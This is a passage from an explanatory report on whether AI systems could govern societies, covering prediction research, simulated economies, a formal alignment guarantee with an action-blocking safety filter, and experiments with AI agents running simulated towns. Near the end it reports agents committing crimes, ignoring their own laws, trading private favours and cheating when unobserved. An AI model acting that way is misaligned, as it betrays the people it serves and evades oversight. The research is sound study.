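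Hayek was criticizing central planning, so his argument applies most strongly to a machine that sets production and prices. A governing system that left markets alone would need much less of this knowledge, but it would still have to guess how shippers and foremen would respond to its taxes.

One reply is that computers have made the problem much smaller. The Polish economist Oskar Lange wrote in the 1960s that a computer could solve the planner's equations in less than a second. That was optimistic, and it assumed somebody had the right numbers to enter. The modern reply relies more on data. Card payments, phones and sensors now record in minutes what a ministry once learned from an annual survey. The self-adjusting tax system that Mökander and Schroeder imagine would learn from such data. In 2025 the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig argued that AI can also capture know-how that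 used to stay with the person on the spot, which strengthens the case for deciding centrally.

These replies work well against Hayek's points about delay and volume, but they are less useful for knowledge that doesn't exist yet. A café owner may not know what she would do if her rent doubled until it happens, so no sensor can record her decision in advance. People also have reasons to hide what they know from whoever taxes them.

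### Predicting people's lives

The Fragile Families Challenge tested how well researchers could predict people's futures from detailed records of their pasts. It used a study of children born in large American cities around 2000, most of them to unmarried mothers. As *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) recounts, interviewers surveyed more than 4,200 families six times over 15 years. In 2017 the organisers gave researchers the data from birth to age nine, along with some families' outcomes at age 15, and asked them to predict the other families' outcomes. The organisers withheld those outcomes so that no team could fit its model to them. The six outcomes were the child's school grades, the child's perseverance, material hardship in the household, eviction, a parent's layoff and a parent's entry into job training.

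The usual score in such tests is R², which compares a model's errors with those from guessing the average for everybody:

R² = 1 − (model's total squared error / total squared error of guessing the average)

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020), by the sociologist Matthew Salganik and his colleagues, reports how well 160 teams predicted six life outcomes. A perfect model would score 1, and a model no better than guessing the average would score 0. The best scores were about 0.2 for material hardship and grades and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes, only slightly better than those of a simple model with four variables. None of these scores is high, but they are hard to compare across outcomes, as *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* explains, partly because 21% of families in the training data had a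 layoff and only 6% had an eviction.

Salganik and others later interviewed 40 of the families to find out why. In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) trace part of the error to things the data could not contain, such as events after the last interview or a helpful relative whom no question covered. This is close to the problem Hayek described. Another part of the error arises because a few thousand families are too few for a model to learn how thousands of variables combine, and data on more families could reduce it.

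Methods have improved since the challenge took place in 2017, but a later analysis of the same study also predicted most outcomes poorly. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) used up to 15,160 models for each of 484 outcomes. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of outcomes the chosen model did no better than guessing the average. Household income and height were much more predictable, at 0.53 and 0.62. The elaborate models had a median gain of only 0.01 over a model with a single variable. However, Cantrell and colleagues used well-established methods and say it is an open question how the newest kinds of model would perform.

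A language model has done better on different data. Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *LifeSentence*, wrote out the lives of about 65,000 people in a German survey as lists of events and trained a 24-billion-parameter model on them. The model correctly predicted both a person's next event and their age when it happened 35.3% of the time, compared with 15.0% for the best conventional method. Most of the improvement was in timing, since the model predicted the right event 61.6% of the time and the conventional method 58.2%. Some events are also easy to predict, such as the end of military service, which is almost always the next event after its start. These scores cannot be compared with the American ones, but they suggest that the earlier failure was partly due to old methods.

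Better data may also help. *Large language models predict cognition and education* reports good predictions from essays that people born in Britain in 1958 wrote as children. It also warns that predicting these outcomes does not explain them. A model may be able to predict from an essay that a child will leave school early, but not whether a grant would keep them there.

This is mainly a problem when a government makes decisions about individuals. If 10,000 families each have an independent 6% chance of eviction, a housing ministry can expect about 600 evictions and will usually be within 50 of the right number, even if it can't predict which families will be evicted. Pension funds rely on the same principle when they estimate how many members will die in a year. In a modest example of this principle, Cantrell and colleagues found that measures combining several survey answers were more predictable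 than single answers. The principle fails when one event affects everybody at once, such as a recession, which can double evictions across the country.

### The AI Economist

If past data cannot show how people would respond to a new policy, a machine might learn from an artificial economy. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), in *The AI Economist*, built one with 4 or 10 simulated taxpayers on a two-dimensional map. They gather resources, trade them and build houses, and some are more skilled than others. Each taxpayer tries to maximise

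utility = (C^(1−η) − 1) / (1−η) − L

where C is money, L is the total effort spent on work, and η sets how quickly extra money loses its value. A separate planner sets the tax rates for each income bracket, and the simulation shares the revenue equally among the taxpayers. The planner can see trades but not skills. Each run lasts ten tax years of 100 steps.

Both the taxpayers and the planner are neural networks that learn by reinforcement learning, so there are two levels of learning. This is unstable, because every change in tax rates changes which behaviour pays, and every change in behaviour alters which rates are best. Zheng and colleagues therefore staggered the training:

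1. The taxpayers learn to work and trade while the training program gradually introduces the cost of effort. If they faced the full cost while still incompetent, they might conclude that work never pays and stop trying.
2. Taxes come in gradually too, with rates that are at first close to random. The taxpayers learn how to respond to many different tax systems.
3. The planner starts to learn in earnest. It sets rates at the beginning of each tax year, the taxpayers adapt, and the planner receives a score for the resulting social welfare.
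4. Both keep adjusting until neither gains much from further changes.

They first tried the method in a simplified economy in which each person makes a single decision. Emmanuel Saez had published a formula for the best tax in such an economy in 2001, and the planner found nearly the same rates. In the full economy with four taxpayers, some learned to game the tax system. The planner still beat the Saez tax by 8% on a weighted average of utilities and by 12% on equality multiplied by productivity.

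Zheng and colleagues claim that their method avoids the Lucas critique because its simulated taxpayers adapt to every new policy. This is right inside the simulation, but predictions for a real country depend on whether the assumptions about taxpayers are correct. The Saez formula shows how much these assumptions matter. In one version, the best tax rate on top earners is 1 / (1 + a × e), where a describes how quickly top earners become rarer as income rises and e describes how strongly income responds to tax. With a = 2, the best rate is 67% if e is 0.25 and 50% if e is 0.5. Simulated tax collection cannot show which value of e is true of real top earners.

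The simulated taxpayers are also perfectly rational and can't emigrate or vote, and their world has no firms, banks or unemployment. Zheng and colleagues say that their conclusions are not meant for any real economy. Members of the same team then fitted a simulator to American pandemic data. *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021) calls the result a proof of concept and does not endorse using its policies.

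### Economies populated by language models

Language models can make simulated citizens behave more like people. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) gave 100 copies of a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, different ages, jobs and opinions drawn from American census statistics. One might be an entrepreneur who resents high taxes, another a teacher who tolerates them. Each chose how many hours to work. Another copy acted as the planner and adjusted tax rates each simulated year, using a record of which rates had worked best. Nobody retrained the models, which learned only from the text they were shown.

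According to the abstract, the language model's taxes improve on Saez's, but the Saez-style taxes did better in the detailed comparison. With seven tax brackets, the language model's schedule raised welfare by 93% over current American rates, and the Saez-style schedule raised it by 114%. The Saez method also did better with three brackets. Its search for rates started from the language model's answer, which helped it.

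Gains of 93% should arouse suspicion. In the seven-bracket version, workers who disliked the tax system lost utility, and a mismatch of one bracket was enough to halve it. A tax schedule could therefore score very well by pleasing the simulated workers, whose opinions nobody compared with those of real taxpayers. Karten and colleagues acknowledge other limits: workers' skills never change, and all the results come from one small model.

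*SimCity* (Feng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) simulated up to 1,000 households, plus firms, a government and a central bank, all run by language models. Over 15 simulated years, the city reproduced several well-known economic patterns. For instance, richer households spent a smaller share of their income on food, and inflation was higher when unemployment was lower.

That last pattern is the one in the Lucas example, so a simulator can reproduce it and still mispredict what happens when a government tries to exploit it. The language models were presumably also trained on economics textbooks that describe these patterns, so reproducing them is weaker evidence than it would be for a model trained without those descriptions.

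Feng and colleagues state that their simulator is not a prediction of reality and that they have not calibrated it numerically to real data. Its agents occasionally make wild decisions, such as changing a price by several orders of magnitude. Each is unlikely, but some will probably occur over hundreds of rounds, so the researchers added simple checks to block them. The simulated city has no markets in shares, bonds or derivatives, so it could not have produced the financial crisis of 2008.

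Simulations like these can be useful even if they don't forecast accurately. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (Li, Das and Shirado, 2025) describes work with a university's emergency planners on a simulated graduation ceremony with 13,000 agents. The planners used the simulation to train volunteers and improve evacuation procedures. They could judge its suggestions against their own experience, but an AI governing alone would have nobody to do this.

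### Testing predictions against real laws

Simulators become more credible when somebody checks them against events. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) is a test of this kind, built from 1,233 laws, bills and other policy documents about AI. Given a measure's name and a summary, with any hint of the outcome removed, a model predicts whether the measure will pass, which of 34 kinds of actor it will affect, what they will do, and whether each will gain or lose. The affected actors may include some that the measure doesn't name. For example, when the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in 2022, the rules affected Dutch toolmakers and Taiwanese factories without naming them.

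The main results cover three of these four predictions. They exclude the predicted actions, such as lobbying or suing, which the models choose from a list of 15.

| Prediction | Method | Score (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Will it pass? | Knowing only the jurisdiction | 0.86 |
| Will it pass? | Model reading the bill | 0.80 |
| Will it pass? | Model reading the bill and the events leading up to it | 0.89 |
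| Whom does it affect? | Model without extra training | 0.39 |
| Whom does it affect? | Small model trained on past cases | 0.62 |
| Does each actor gain or lose? | One model considering all actors together | 0.77 |
| Does each actor gain or lose? | A separate agent for each actor | 0.65 |

The scores for passage average the accuracy on measures that passed and on those that failed, so guessing would earn about 0.5. Knowing where a measure came from helped almost as much as reading it along with its history. The other scores combine the share of the model's answers that were right with the share of true cases it found. For gains and losses, guessing would earn about 0.5 if the two were equally common, so 0.77 is well above chance. Simulating a society of separate agents lowered the score, and letting them talk to each other raised it only partway back, to 0.70. On a smaller set of cases checked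 by people, training on past measures raised a small model's score from 0.60 to 0.72.

These figures probably understate what current models can do. Most predictions came from GPT-3.5, whose training data end in 2021, because a newer model might have seen the outcomes in training. But the task is much easier than governing. A prediction that chipmakers will lose money gets full marks whether they lose a million dollars or five billion, while a government needs the amount to decide whether the policy is worth it. A formal guarantee of safe government would also need a limit on how wrong that amount could be. And the answers used to grade the predictions come from documents about what followed each measure, which cannot fully separate its effects from everything else that happened.

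### AI forecasters and human forecasters

AI systems have made faster progress at forecasting events. In ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's ongoing contest, models and people give probabilities for questions whose answers nobody yet knows. Forecasts are graded by Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025 the institute reported an adjusted score of 0.081 for superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier contests, and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. Models had already overtaken the general public, and the institute projected that they would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. In the Metaculus Cup that summer, a system from the British start-up Mantic came eighth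 among more than 500 entrants. Those results are a year old, and today's models are much stronger, so the gap may already have closed.

An excellent forecaster could still be a poor policymaker. Someone can correctly put the chance of a recession at 70% without knowing whether a tax cut would prevent it. Asking for a forecast that is conditional on the policy doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the government asks whether unemployment will exceed 6% if the central bank raises interest rates in March. A good forecaster knows that the bank is more likely to raise rates when the economy is strong, and so gives a low probability. A government that compared this with the forecast for unchanged rates could wrongly conclude that raising rates lowers unemployment.

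Contests also can't easily correct this error. A forecast can be scored only once it's known whether the event happened. If a government asks for forecasts under five different policies and adopts one, the other four forecasts are never scored, so a system could be badly wrong about all four and keep a perfect record.

Experiments avoid this problem because they measure outcomes with and without the intervention. In 2024 Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues used GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 American survey experiments. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured effects and were about as accurate as human forecasters' predictions, or more so. This is the best evidence that language models contain some information about causes in society. But most of those experiments measured how people answered questions after reading a short text, and GPT-4's predictions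 were less accurate for large trials of ways to change behaviour.

### Where prediction is good enough

Prediction is most reliable when a government makes many similar decisions, sees the results quickly and can change course. A tax office can send two versions of a reminder letter to random groups and know within weeks which one brings in more money, with little need for a theory of how taxpayers behave. It should still run its own trial before trusting published ones, because Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos found an average improvement of 1.4 percentage points in 126 trials of such nudges by American government units, compared with 8.7 in trials published in academic journals. A machine is also well suited to predicting demand for hospital beds and the number of people who qualify for a benefit, because past patterns change slowly and errors show up soon.

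Frequent feedback can make up for poor forecasts. In November 2021, the Bank of England expected inflation to peak at about 5% the following spring. It reached 11.1% in October 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine and energy prices soared. The error did harm, but the Bank received new figures every month and could keep raising interest rates. A machine in the same position would need a sensible rule for responding to surprises more than the ability to foresee the war.

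Trials are less reliable guides to the effects of a nationwide policy. In France, Bruno Crépon, Esther Duflo and colleagues varied the share of young jobseekers in each area who received help finding work. Those who got help did better, but partly by taking jobs that others would have had. A system that tested the programme on a few people would have overestimated the benefit of extending it to everyone. Randomising whole towns or regions, as the French researchers did, catches some of these effects, though it takes longer and leaves fewer cases to compare.

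Governments have little evidence to learn from before the largest decisions, such as a pension reform, and in a military stand-off the other side is also trying to be unpredictable. Human governments can't predict these outcomes reliably either, so weak prediction alone doesn't show that a machine would do worse. But a country leaves a currency union only once, and the first useful data arrive after it has left, so a machine's record on tax letters and hospital beds is very weak evidence of how it would handle the exit.

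## What would a mathematical guarantee of safe government require?

A proof might show that a machine is fit to take a country out of a currency union, even if a track record cannot. In *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024) attempt such a proof. Developers usually treat an AI system as aligned until it visibly misbehaves. Berdoz and Wattenhofer argue that this is not good enough for a government, because one bad decision could outweigh all the benefits of using the machine. They therefore define alignment as a quantity and prove that a machine can come within any chosen distance of the best possible government if its world model is accurate enough. How this affects the infeasibility argument depends on how accurate the world model must be.

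### Society as a Markov decision process

In slides for a talk on the paper, Berdoz and Wattenhofer reduce government to two jobs: predicting what each course of action would do to society, and selecting the one that produces the most welfare. They model these jobs as a Markov decision process, a standard description of repeated decisions with uncertain results. It has five parts:

- the states that society can be in, where each state describes every person and their surroundings
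- the actions that people have delegated to the machine
- the probability p(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′
- the reward for each action, which here is the expected social welfare of the next state
- a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, which sets how much the next step's welfare counts relative to this step's

Suppose a country in recession can choose between stimulus and austerity. Stimulus has a 70% probability of bringing growth next year, and austerity has a 40% probability. If welfare is 0.8 in a year of growth and 0.4 in a recession, the reward for stimulus is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68, and the reward for austerity is 0.56. But stimulus also adds debt, which affects later years, so the model's state has to include debt. In a Markov process the probabilities depend only on the present state and the action, so the state must include anything from the past that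 still matters. That includes people's expectations, since a model without them would fail in the way Lucas described.

Berdoz and Wattenhofer calculate welfare in each state with one of the power means, and then add up the future:

total welfare = w₁ + γw₂ + γ²w₃ + …

With γ = 0.95 and welfare between 0 and 1, the total lies between 0 and 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. On their definition, an agent is aligned if and only if it always takes the actions that maximise the expected value of this total. Its motives don't matter, so a machine with strange goals counts as aligned if its actions are the best available, and a well-meaning machine that miscalculates does not.

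No human government has met this standard, and no machine could be expected to meet it exactly. Berdoz and Wattenhofer therefore define a *probably approximately aligned* policy, where a policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. From any given state, such a policy must satisfy

expected total welfare ≥ best achievable total − ε

with a probability of at least 1 − δ. The designer chooses both tolerances: ε limits the loss of welfare, and δ limits the chance of exceeding that loss. The guarantee is relative to the best achievable total, so it promises little to a country whose options are all bad.

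### The planning algorithm

To prove that such policies exist, Berdoz and Wattenhofer construct one. Whenever a decision is due, the machine does the following:

1. For each available action, it uses the world model to generate K possible next states.
2. It asks n randomly chosen people how well off they would be in each of those states, combines their answers with the welfare function, and averages the results. This estimates the action's immediate reward.
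3. It generates another C next states for each action and repeats the whole procedure from each of them, until it has looked H steps ahead.
4. Working backwards from the last step, it gives each state the score of its best action, multiplies later scores by γ, and adds them to the immediate rewards.
5. It takes the action with the highest total.

This is a modified version of an algorithm that Michael Kearns, Yishay Mansour and Andrew Ng published in 2002. They assumed a perfect simulator and known rewards. Berdoz and Wattenhofer allow errors in both, which makes the result relevant to government.

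The number of simulations does not depend on how many states society could be in, which matters because there are practically infinitely many. But the number of simulations grows exponentially with H, the number of steps the machine looks ahead. If the machine had ten actions and generated only three next states for each, every extra step would multiply the work by 30, and looking five steps ahead would take over 24 million simulations.

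### How accurate the world model must be

The theorem measures the world model's error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the true probabilities p with the model's probabilities p̂:

D(p‖p̂) = sum over all next states of p(s′) × ln(p(s′) / p̂(s′))

The divergence is zero if the two agree exactly. If an event's true probability is 50% and the model's estimate is 60%, the divergence is about 0.02.

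Theorem 2 states that a probably approximately aligned policy exists, and that a computer could run it, if for every state and every action

D(p‖p̂) < ε²(1 − γ)⁴ / (8ΔW²)

where ΔW is the gap between the highest and lowest possible total welfare. Suppose that γ is 0.95 and ε is 10% of the welfare range. This is a lax guarantee, since it would let everybody's well-being be a tenth of the scale lower than it could be, every year for ever. With ΔW = 20 and ε = 2, the limit is

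2² × 0.05⁴ / (8 × 20²) ≈ 0.0000000078

or about 8 in a billion. For an event with a true probability of 50%, the model's estimate may be wrong by only about 0.006 percentage points. The estimate of 60% exceeds the limit by a factor of more than two million.

Estimating an event's probability with a standard error that small would take about 64 million independent repetitions of the event. No government has close to that many comparable recessions to study, and the theorem requires this accuracy in every possible state of society, including those no country has experienced.

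The limit is even harder to meet for rare events. If the true chance of a disaster is one in a million and the model's estimate is one in a billion, the divergence is about 0.000006, more than 700 times the limit. If the model assigns zero probability to something that can happen, the divergence is infinite. The simulated city without a stock market would fail for this reason alone if anyone used it as the world model for a country that has one.

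The limit is so strict because errors accumulate in three ways. A wrong probability distorts the machine's estimate of future welfare after the next state, which can be worth up to 20 years of welfare when γ = 0.95. The planner makes the same kind of error at each simulated step, which can multiply the damage by another 20. It then acts on its flawed estimates year after year, which adds a third factor of 20. Dividing the loss by the total welfare range cancels one of these factors, leaving 20 × 20 = 400.

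The permitted error also depends on the length of a step. With the same annual discounting, a machine that decided monthly would have a γ of about 0.996. Its permitted error on a 50–50 event would be roughly 140 times smaller, because it would have more chances to make each mistake.

### The cost of planning

Theorem 3 gives values of H, K, C and n that are large enough for the guarantee to hold. The figures below are based on a well-being scale from 0 to 1, social welfare measured as the ordinary average, ten possible actions for the machine, and a δ of 5%. They are also based on a perfect world model, which minimizes the computation needed.

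With γ = 0.95 and the same 10% tolerance, the machine has to look 144 steps ahead. At each point it needs about 8.1 billion simulated next states per action to estimate the reward, and about 2.9 trillion more to continue the search. It has to run the world model roughly 10^1,936 times for a single decision. For comparison, the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. One line of the published proof has K where the previous line requires the larger number C, but these figures also satisfy the stricter requirement.

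In a country of ten million, the machine would have to poll 99.94% of the population, all but about 6,000 people. An ordinary opinion poll needs only a thousand because an error of a few points on one question is acceptable. The proof requires the error on each state to be below a tenth of a percentage point, and a vast number of estimates to be right at the same time. The people polled would also have to rate every simulated future. In practice, a model of their preferences would have to supply those ratings, and its errors would need a guarantee too.

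The cost depends heavily on how much the machine cares about the future:

| Discount factor γ | Weight of welfare ten steps later | Permitted error on a 50–50 event, in percentage points | Planning depth | Model calls per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.6 | 8 | over 10^59 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 0.025 | 64 | over 10^750 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.006 | 144 | over 10^1,900 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.00025 | 895 | over 10^15,000 |

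A machine with a γ of 0.5 and yearly steps could ignore almost everything that happens after ten years, so it would be useless for pensions. It would also still need more calls than any computer could make.

Ten is also a very small number of actions. Berdoz and Wattenhofer assume a finite number on the reasonable ground that people can decide what to delegate. But even a budget with only 20 lines, each of which the machine can cut, keep or raise, has about 3.5 billion possible versions.

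### Could the requirement be weaker?

A model that meets the theorem's accuracy limit is accurate enough, but the true requirement is looser, so some less accurate models would also work.

Much of the strictness of Theorem 2's limit of 0.006 percentage points comes from its planning method. If a machine could find the exact best policy for its own world model, the simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning, would limit the damage from errors in the model. With γ = 0.95 and a tolerance of 10%, the machine could then misjudge a 50–50 event by 0.25 percentage points, which is 40 times as much as under Theorem 2. However, finding the exact best policy is usually impossible when there are infinitely many states.

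The requirement can't be relaxed much further than that, at least in the worst case. A policy could look perfect but carry a 0.55% chance each year of permanently reducing welfare to zero. A machine whose model overlooked this risk would choose the policy over a safe alternative that looked very slightly worse, and would lose about 10% of the welfare range. No planning algorithm could prevent this, because the error is in the model. Most errors are far less harmful, since few events are permanent and affect everybody. But a guarantee has to cover the harmful errors too, and a government has the least data on those.

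The amount of computation is probably easier to reduce. Go also has far too many possible continuations to search, but programs play it better than any human by using neural networks to judge positions and ignore unpromising moves. A governing system could take similar shortcuts, but Theorem 3 would no longer cover it unless somebody could prove that its judgements were accurate. Berdoz and Wattenhofer expect that a more efficient algorithm might partly solve the computation problem but would not help with prediction. They doubt that their policy could be a primary tool for social decisions, because it would maximise "a dubious approximation of social welfare".

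### Safe policies

Berdoz and Wattenhofer's practical proposal is therefore more modest. Some other system, such as an agent built on a language model, proposes actions, and a filter blocks any action that it can't show to be safe. An action is safe if the best future still available after it has an expected value of at least ω, a floor set by the designer. For example, if total welfare ranges from 0 to 20, the designer might set the floor at 10. They stress that this works whatever the agent is really trying to achieve, because the filter's decision depends only on each action's predicted consequences.

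The filter scores actions with the same simulations and polls as the full planner. It allows an action only if

estimated score ≥ γω + U_max + α

where U_max is the highest possible welfare in one step and α is a safety margin for everything that could be wrong with the estimate. If γ is 0.95 and the floor is 10, the threshold is 10.5 plus the margin. An action with an estimated score of 16 passes only if the margin is at most 5.5.

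A poor world model makes the margin large. Each percentage point of possible error in the model's probability for a 50–50 event adds 8 to the margin, so even with unlimited simulations the action that scored 16 would fail once the possible error exceeded about 0.7 points. Above about 2.4 points, the filter would block every action, even with a floor of zero, which every action meets by definition. With that floor, the threshold would be the margin plus 1, so a margin above 19 would put it above the highest possible score of 20. Berdoz and Wattenhofer acknowledge that low accuracy would eventually prevent a safe policy from taking any action.

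A machine that only gives advice can safely refuse to act, but a government often can't. If the filter blocks every version of the budget, salaries stop or last year's budget continues, and the filter has approved neither outcome. If the filter approved the action that led to the present state, the guarantee still means that, with high probability, a tolerable future is open when the machine stops, but somebody else has to find it.

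The filter also requires too much computation. Suppose the world model is perfect, the floor is 10 and the machine has ten actions. Under the published formula, the filter would have to look at least 29 steps ahead and run the model more than 10^180 times to approve even an action with the best possible future, with a 5% chance of error. That is a tiny fraction of the computation the full planner needs, but it is still impossible. A usable filter would need a different way of estimating scores.

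The definition of safety also permits some alarming behaviour. It requires a good future to remain available, but the machine doesn't have to choose it. The machine could keep everybody at the lowest level of welfare every year, as long as recovery remained possible the following year. The floor also applies to an average over possible outcomes. An action with a 60% chance of the best future and a 40% chance of permanent ruin has an expected value of 12, so it counts as safe with a floor of 10.

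A later proposal, *Admissibility Alignment* (2026), also uses repeated simulation to decide which of a system's proposed actions may go ahead, but it examines the whole distribution of outcomes rather than the average. A designer could therefore reject the gamble because of its 40% chance of ruin. The method still depends on predictions of what each action would do, and it could allow the gamble if the simulator put the chance of ruin at 4% instead of 40%.

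### What the model leaves out

Berdoz and Wattenhofer state the assumptions behind their guarantee. The most serious practical limitation is that nobody can measure the world model's error exactly without knowing the true probabilities, which would make an approximate model unnecessary. They suggest using a cautious estimate of the error. That could work for decisions a government has made thousands of times, since the model's past predictions can be compared with the results. It is hard to see how anyone could estimate the error for a war or a currency exit, and a cautious figure would probably be so large that the filter would reject every action.

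They also assume that people's preferences never change, although a tax or school policy can change them, and that the population is fixed, with no births, deaths or migration. A fixed population is hard to reconcile with a planning depth of 144 steps, because if each step is a year, nearly everyone whose welfare the machine is planning for will die well before the end. They also assume that the people polled can observe and judge an entire state of society. A pensioner would have to know how a simulated reform had affected hospitals, wages and the army before she could say how well off she would be. She would also have to answer honestly, since someone who rates every disliked future at zero gains influence over the average.

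Their method scores each state separately, so it can't account for who has already suffered. Suppose one policy always gives Ann a welfare of 1 and Bob 0, while another makes them take turns. In every year one person has 1 and the other has 0, so both policies get the same total. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead measures fairness by what each person receives over the whole period. The best action then depends on history. If one person has accumulated 10 and the other 2, a rule that favours the worse-off gives the next unit to the second person, but if their positions were reversed, it would go to the first. A machine can handle this by adding everyone's accumulated welfare to the state. This makes the world a Markov process again, though the state must then include a running total for each citizen.

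Using a single discount factor for everyone is another simplification. If one person discounts at 0.9 per step and another at 0.99, the second person's welfare counts over 100 times as much as the first's after 50 steps. A machine that takes both into account should favour impatient people early and patient people later. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (2026) calculates strategies for this case. In one of its examples, the best strategy departs from the long-term plan for the first two steps, and in others it follows that plan from the start. Such a strategy has to keep track of time, while Berdoz and Wattenhofer's policies depend only on the present state.

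Describing society in less detail is one way to make the planning manageable. In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, a top-level policy works with an abstract model of the world and assigns detailed tasks to systems that plan only a short way ahead. Stakeholders review reports on the proposed policy and on what would happen without it, then decide collectively whether to adopt it. A coarser description reduces computation, but it can represent two countries with the same debt and unemployment as identical when people in only one of them expect a devaluation. The same interest rate could then have quite different effects in each country.

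## How do AI agents behave when they govern simulated societies?

No proof yet covers a real government, but researchers can put AI models in charge of a small simulated society, where mistakes don't harm real people, and observe how they govern.

### A town where money stops moving

In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026), 100 AI agents ran the economy of a simulated town based on the Lakeside district of Pokhara, Nepal. The agents worked shifts, bought food and talked to each other, and some owned businesses and could set prices and wages. Most runs used the model Qwen3.8-27B and lasted two simulated weeks, but four lasted 12 weeks and one lasted 26. The software accounted for every rupee, so the researchers could follow money through the town.

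One study compared simulated resort runs with few tourists to runs with 12 times as many arrivals. Business revenue was 4.6 times as high in the busy runs, because 1.5 times as many businesses made sales and each took in about three times as much. But total wages were only 3% higher, a difference that chance could explain, and owners changed about 0.3% of the 3,981 menu prices in both cases. In a real resort, busy owners would probably raise prices and compete for staff. The simulated owners hardly tried to do either, and agents used the price-setting tool only about 18 times per run, out of some 28,000 tool calls.

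In other runs, 20 randomly chosen agents received 5,000 rupees each. Thirteen days later they still held 96.7% of the money. Regmi and colleagues estimate that the agents spent 3% to 4% of it, compared with 20% to 50% for typical human households. That comparison is a little unfair, because human studies usually cover a longer period, such as the three months in one influential study of American tax rebates.

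Replacing the model with gpt-oss-20b lowered the agents' median wealth by 23% and more than doubled the share of economic actions that failed. Removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect on the economy, although six pairs of runs were too few to detect a small one. A policy test in this town could therefore give different results depending on which model controlled the agents.

The town had no parliament or treasury, so the simulation shows how AI agents use economic power, not how they govern. Prices were also sticky partly by design, and nobody tried reminding the owners that they could raise wages. Still, the unused tools are a bad sign, because a governing system would control thousands of tax rates, benefits and regulations, and it could do harm just by leaving them unchanged when conditions changed.

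### Towns with laws and votes

Emergence AI, a start-up that makes AI for businesses, gave its agents political powers too. Fortune (2026) reports that the company set up five simulated towns for 15 days each. Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini models each ran one town, and a mixture of models ran the fifth. According to NDTV, each town had ten agents, over 40 locations and the same laws against theft, property destruction and deception. The agents could propose measures and vote on them.

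The crime counts below are the company's own, some as reported by the blog alphai.cz (2026). Gizmodo and heise's *Research simulation* describe how some of the towns ended.

| Who ran the town | Crimes | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0 | A largely stable democracy |
| GPT-5 Mini | 2 | All ten agents died within a week |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | The society collapsed after four days |
| Mixed models | 352 | Three agents survived |
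| Gemini | 683 | Crime kept rising for all 15 days |

GPT-5 Mini's town had the second-least crime, partly because its agents did very little. They also neglected tasks they needed to survive. Grok's agents passed laws, but heise reports that nobody obeyed them.

Emergence concluded that over long periods, agents start "exploring the boundaries" of their rules. That may be right, but each town ran only once, so we can't tell how much of the difference between them was luck. Some of it may also be because GPT-5 Mini and Grok 4.1 Fast were cheaper versions of their makers' models. The mixed town went badly even though it included Claude agents. A model that keeps order among copies of itself may not do so among other models, although a single run is weak evidence for that too.

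### Sharing a lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which AI agents share a resource that grows back. In one version, the agents fish from the same lake. Each month they privately decide how much to catch, and then they discuss it. Suppose the remaining fish double every month, up to a limit of 100 tons. Starting from a full lake, five agents can each take 10 tons a month indefinitely. If each takes 15, only 25 tons remain, which grow to 50, too little for the same catch the next month.

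A run lasts at most 12 months. In the original experiments, only the most powerful models of the time could keep the resource from collapsing, and even the best of them did so in fewer than 54% of runs. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most of the failures to an inability to reason about the long-term consequences of each catch. Consistent with this, agents did much better when the researchers added one sentence to their instructions. According to *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), the sentence states the largest catch per agent that would not shrink the stock. But supplying that limit does the hardest part of the job for the agents, because a real fisheries ministry has to estimate it from incomplete surveys while the fishing industry disputes it.

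In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents also write the laws. They can fine members for excessive catches, move resources between members or expel someone. In the harshest version, fishing alone can't support all five. The agents wrote laws that would have saved the group, including laws that removed members, and then voted them down. Many human councils would also refuse to expel a neighbour to save the rest, so this isn't clearly a failure. A single sentence of framing also changed how readily the agents sacrificed each other or themselves, which is more worrying because a famine policy shouldn't depend on wording.

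GovSim gives every agent the same rights, unlike a state. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) instead put agents in a hierarchy under a manager. Five of the six models traded private favours when the manager's job was paid. Claude made almost as many deals when the job was unpaid (20 per 100 agent-rounds, compared with 23.8 when it was paid), while GPT-4o made none in either case. According to the study, an outsider can't easily tell whether such a deal is corruption or ordinary leadership. The study also found behaviour that is easier to judge, such as cheating when nobody was watching.

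### Leading a civilisation

In the computer game Civilization VI, each player leads a civilisation through 300 or more turns of city building, research, diplomacy and war. *CivBench* (Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Kimi-K2.5 against the game's built-in opponents. The models used 76 tools to look up information and give orders. They won 3 of 23 games, all 3 in the easiest scenario. Even an average player loses most games against several opponents, so the number of wins is not very informative and the logs are more useful.

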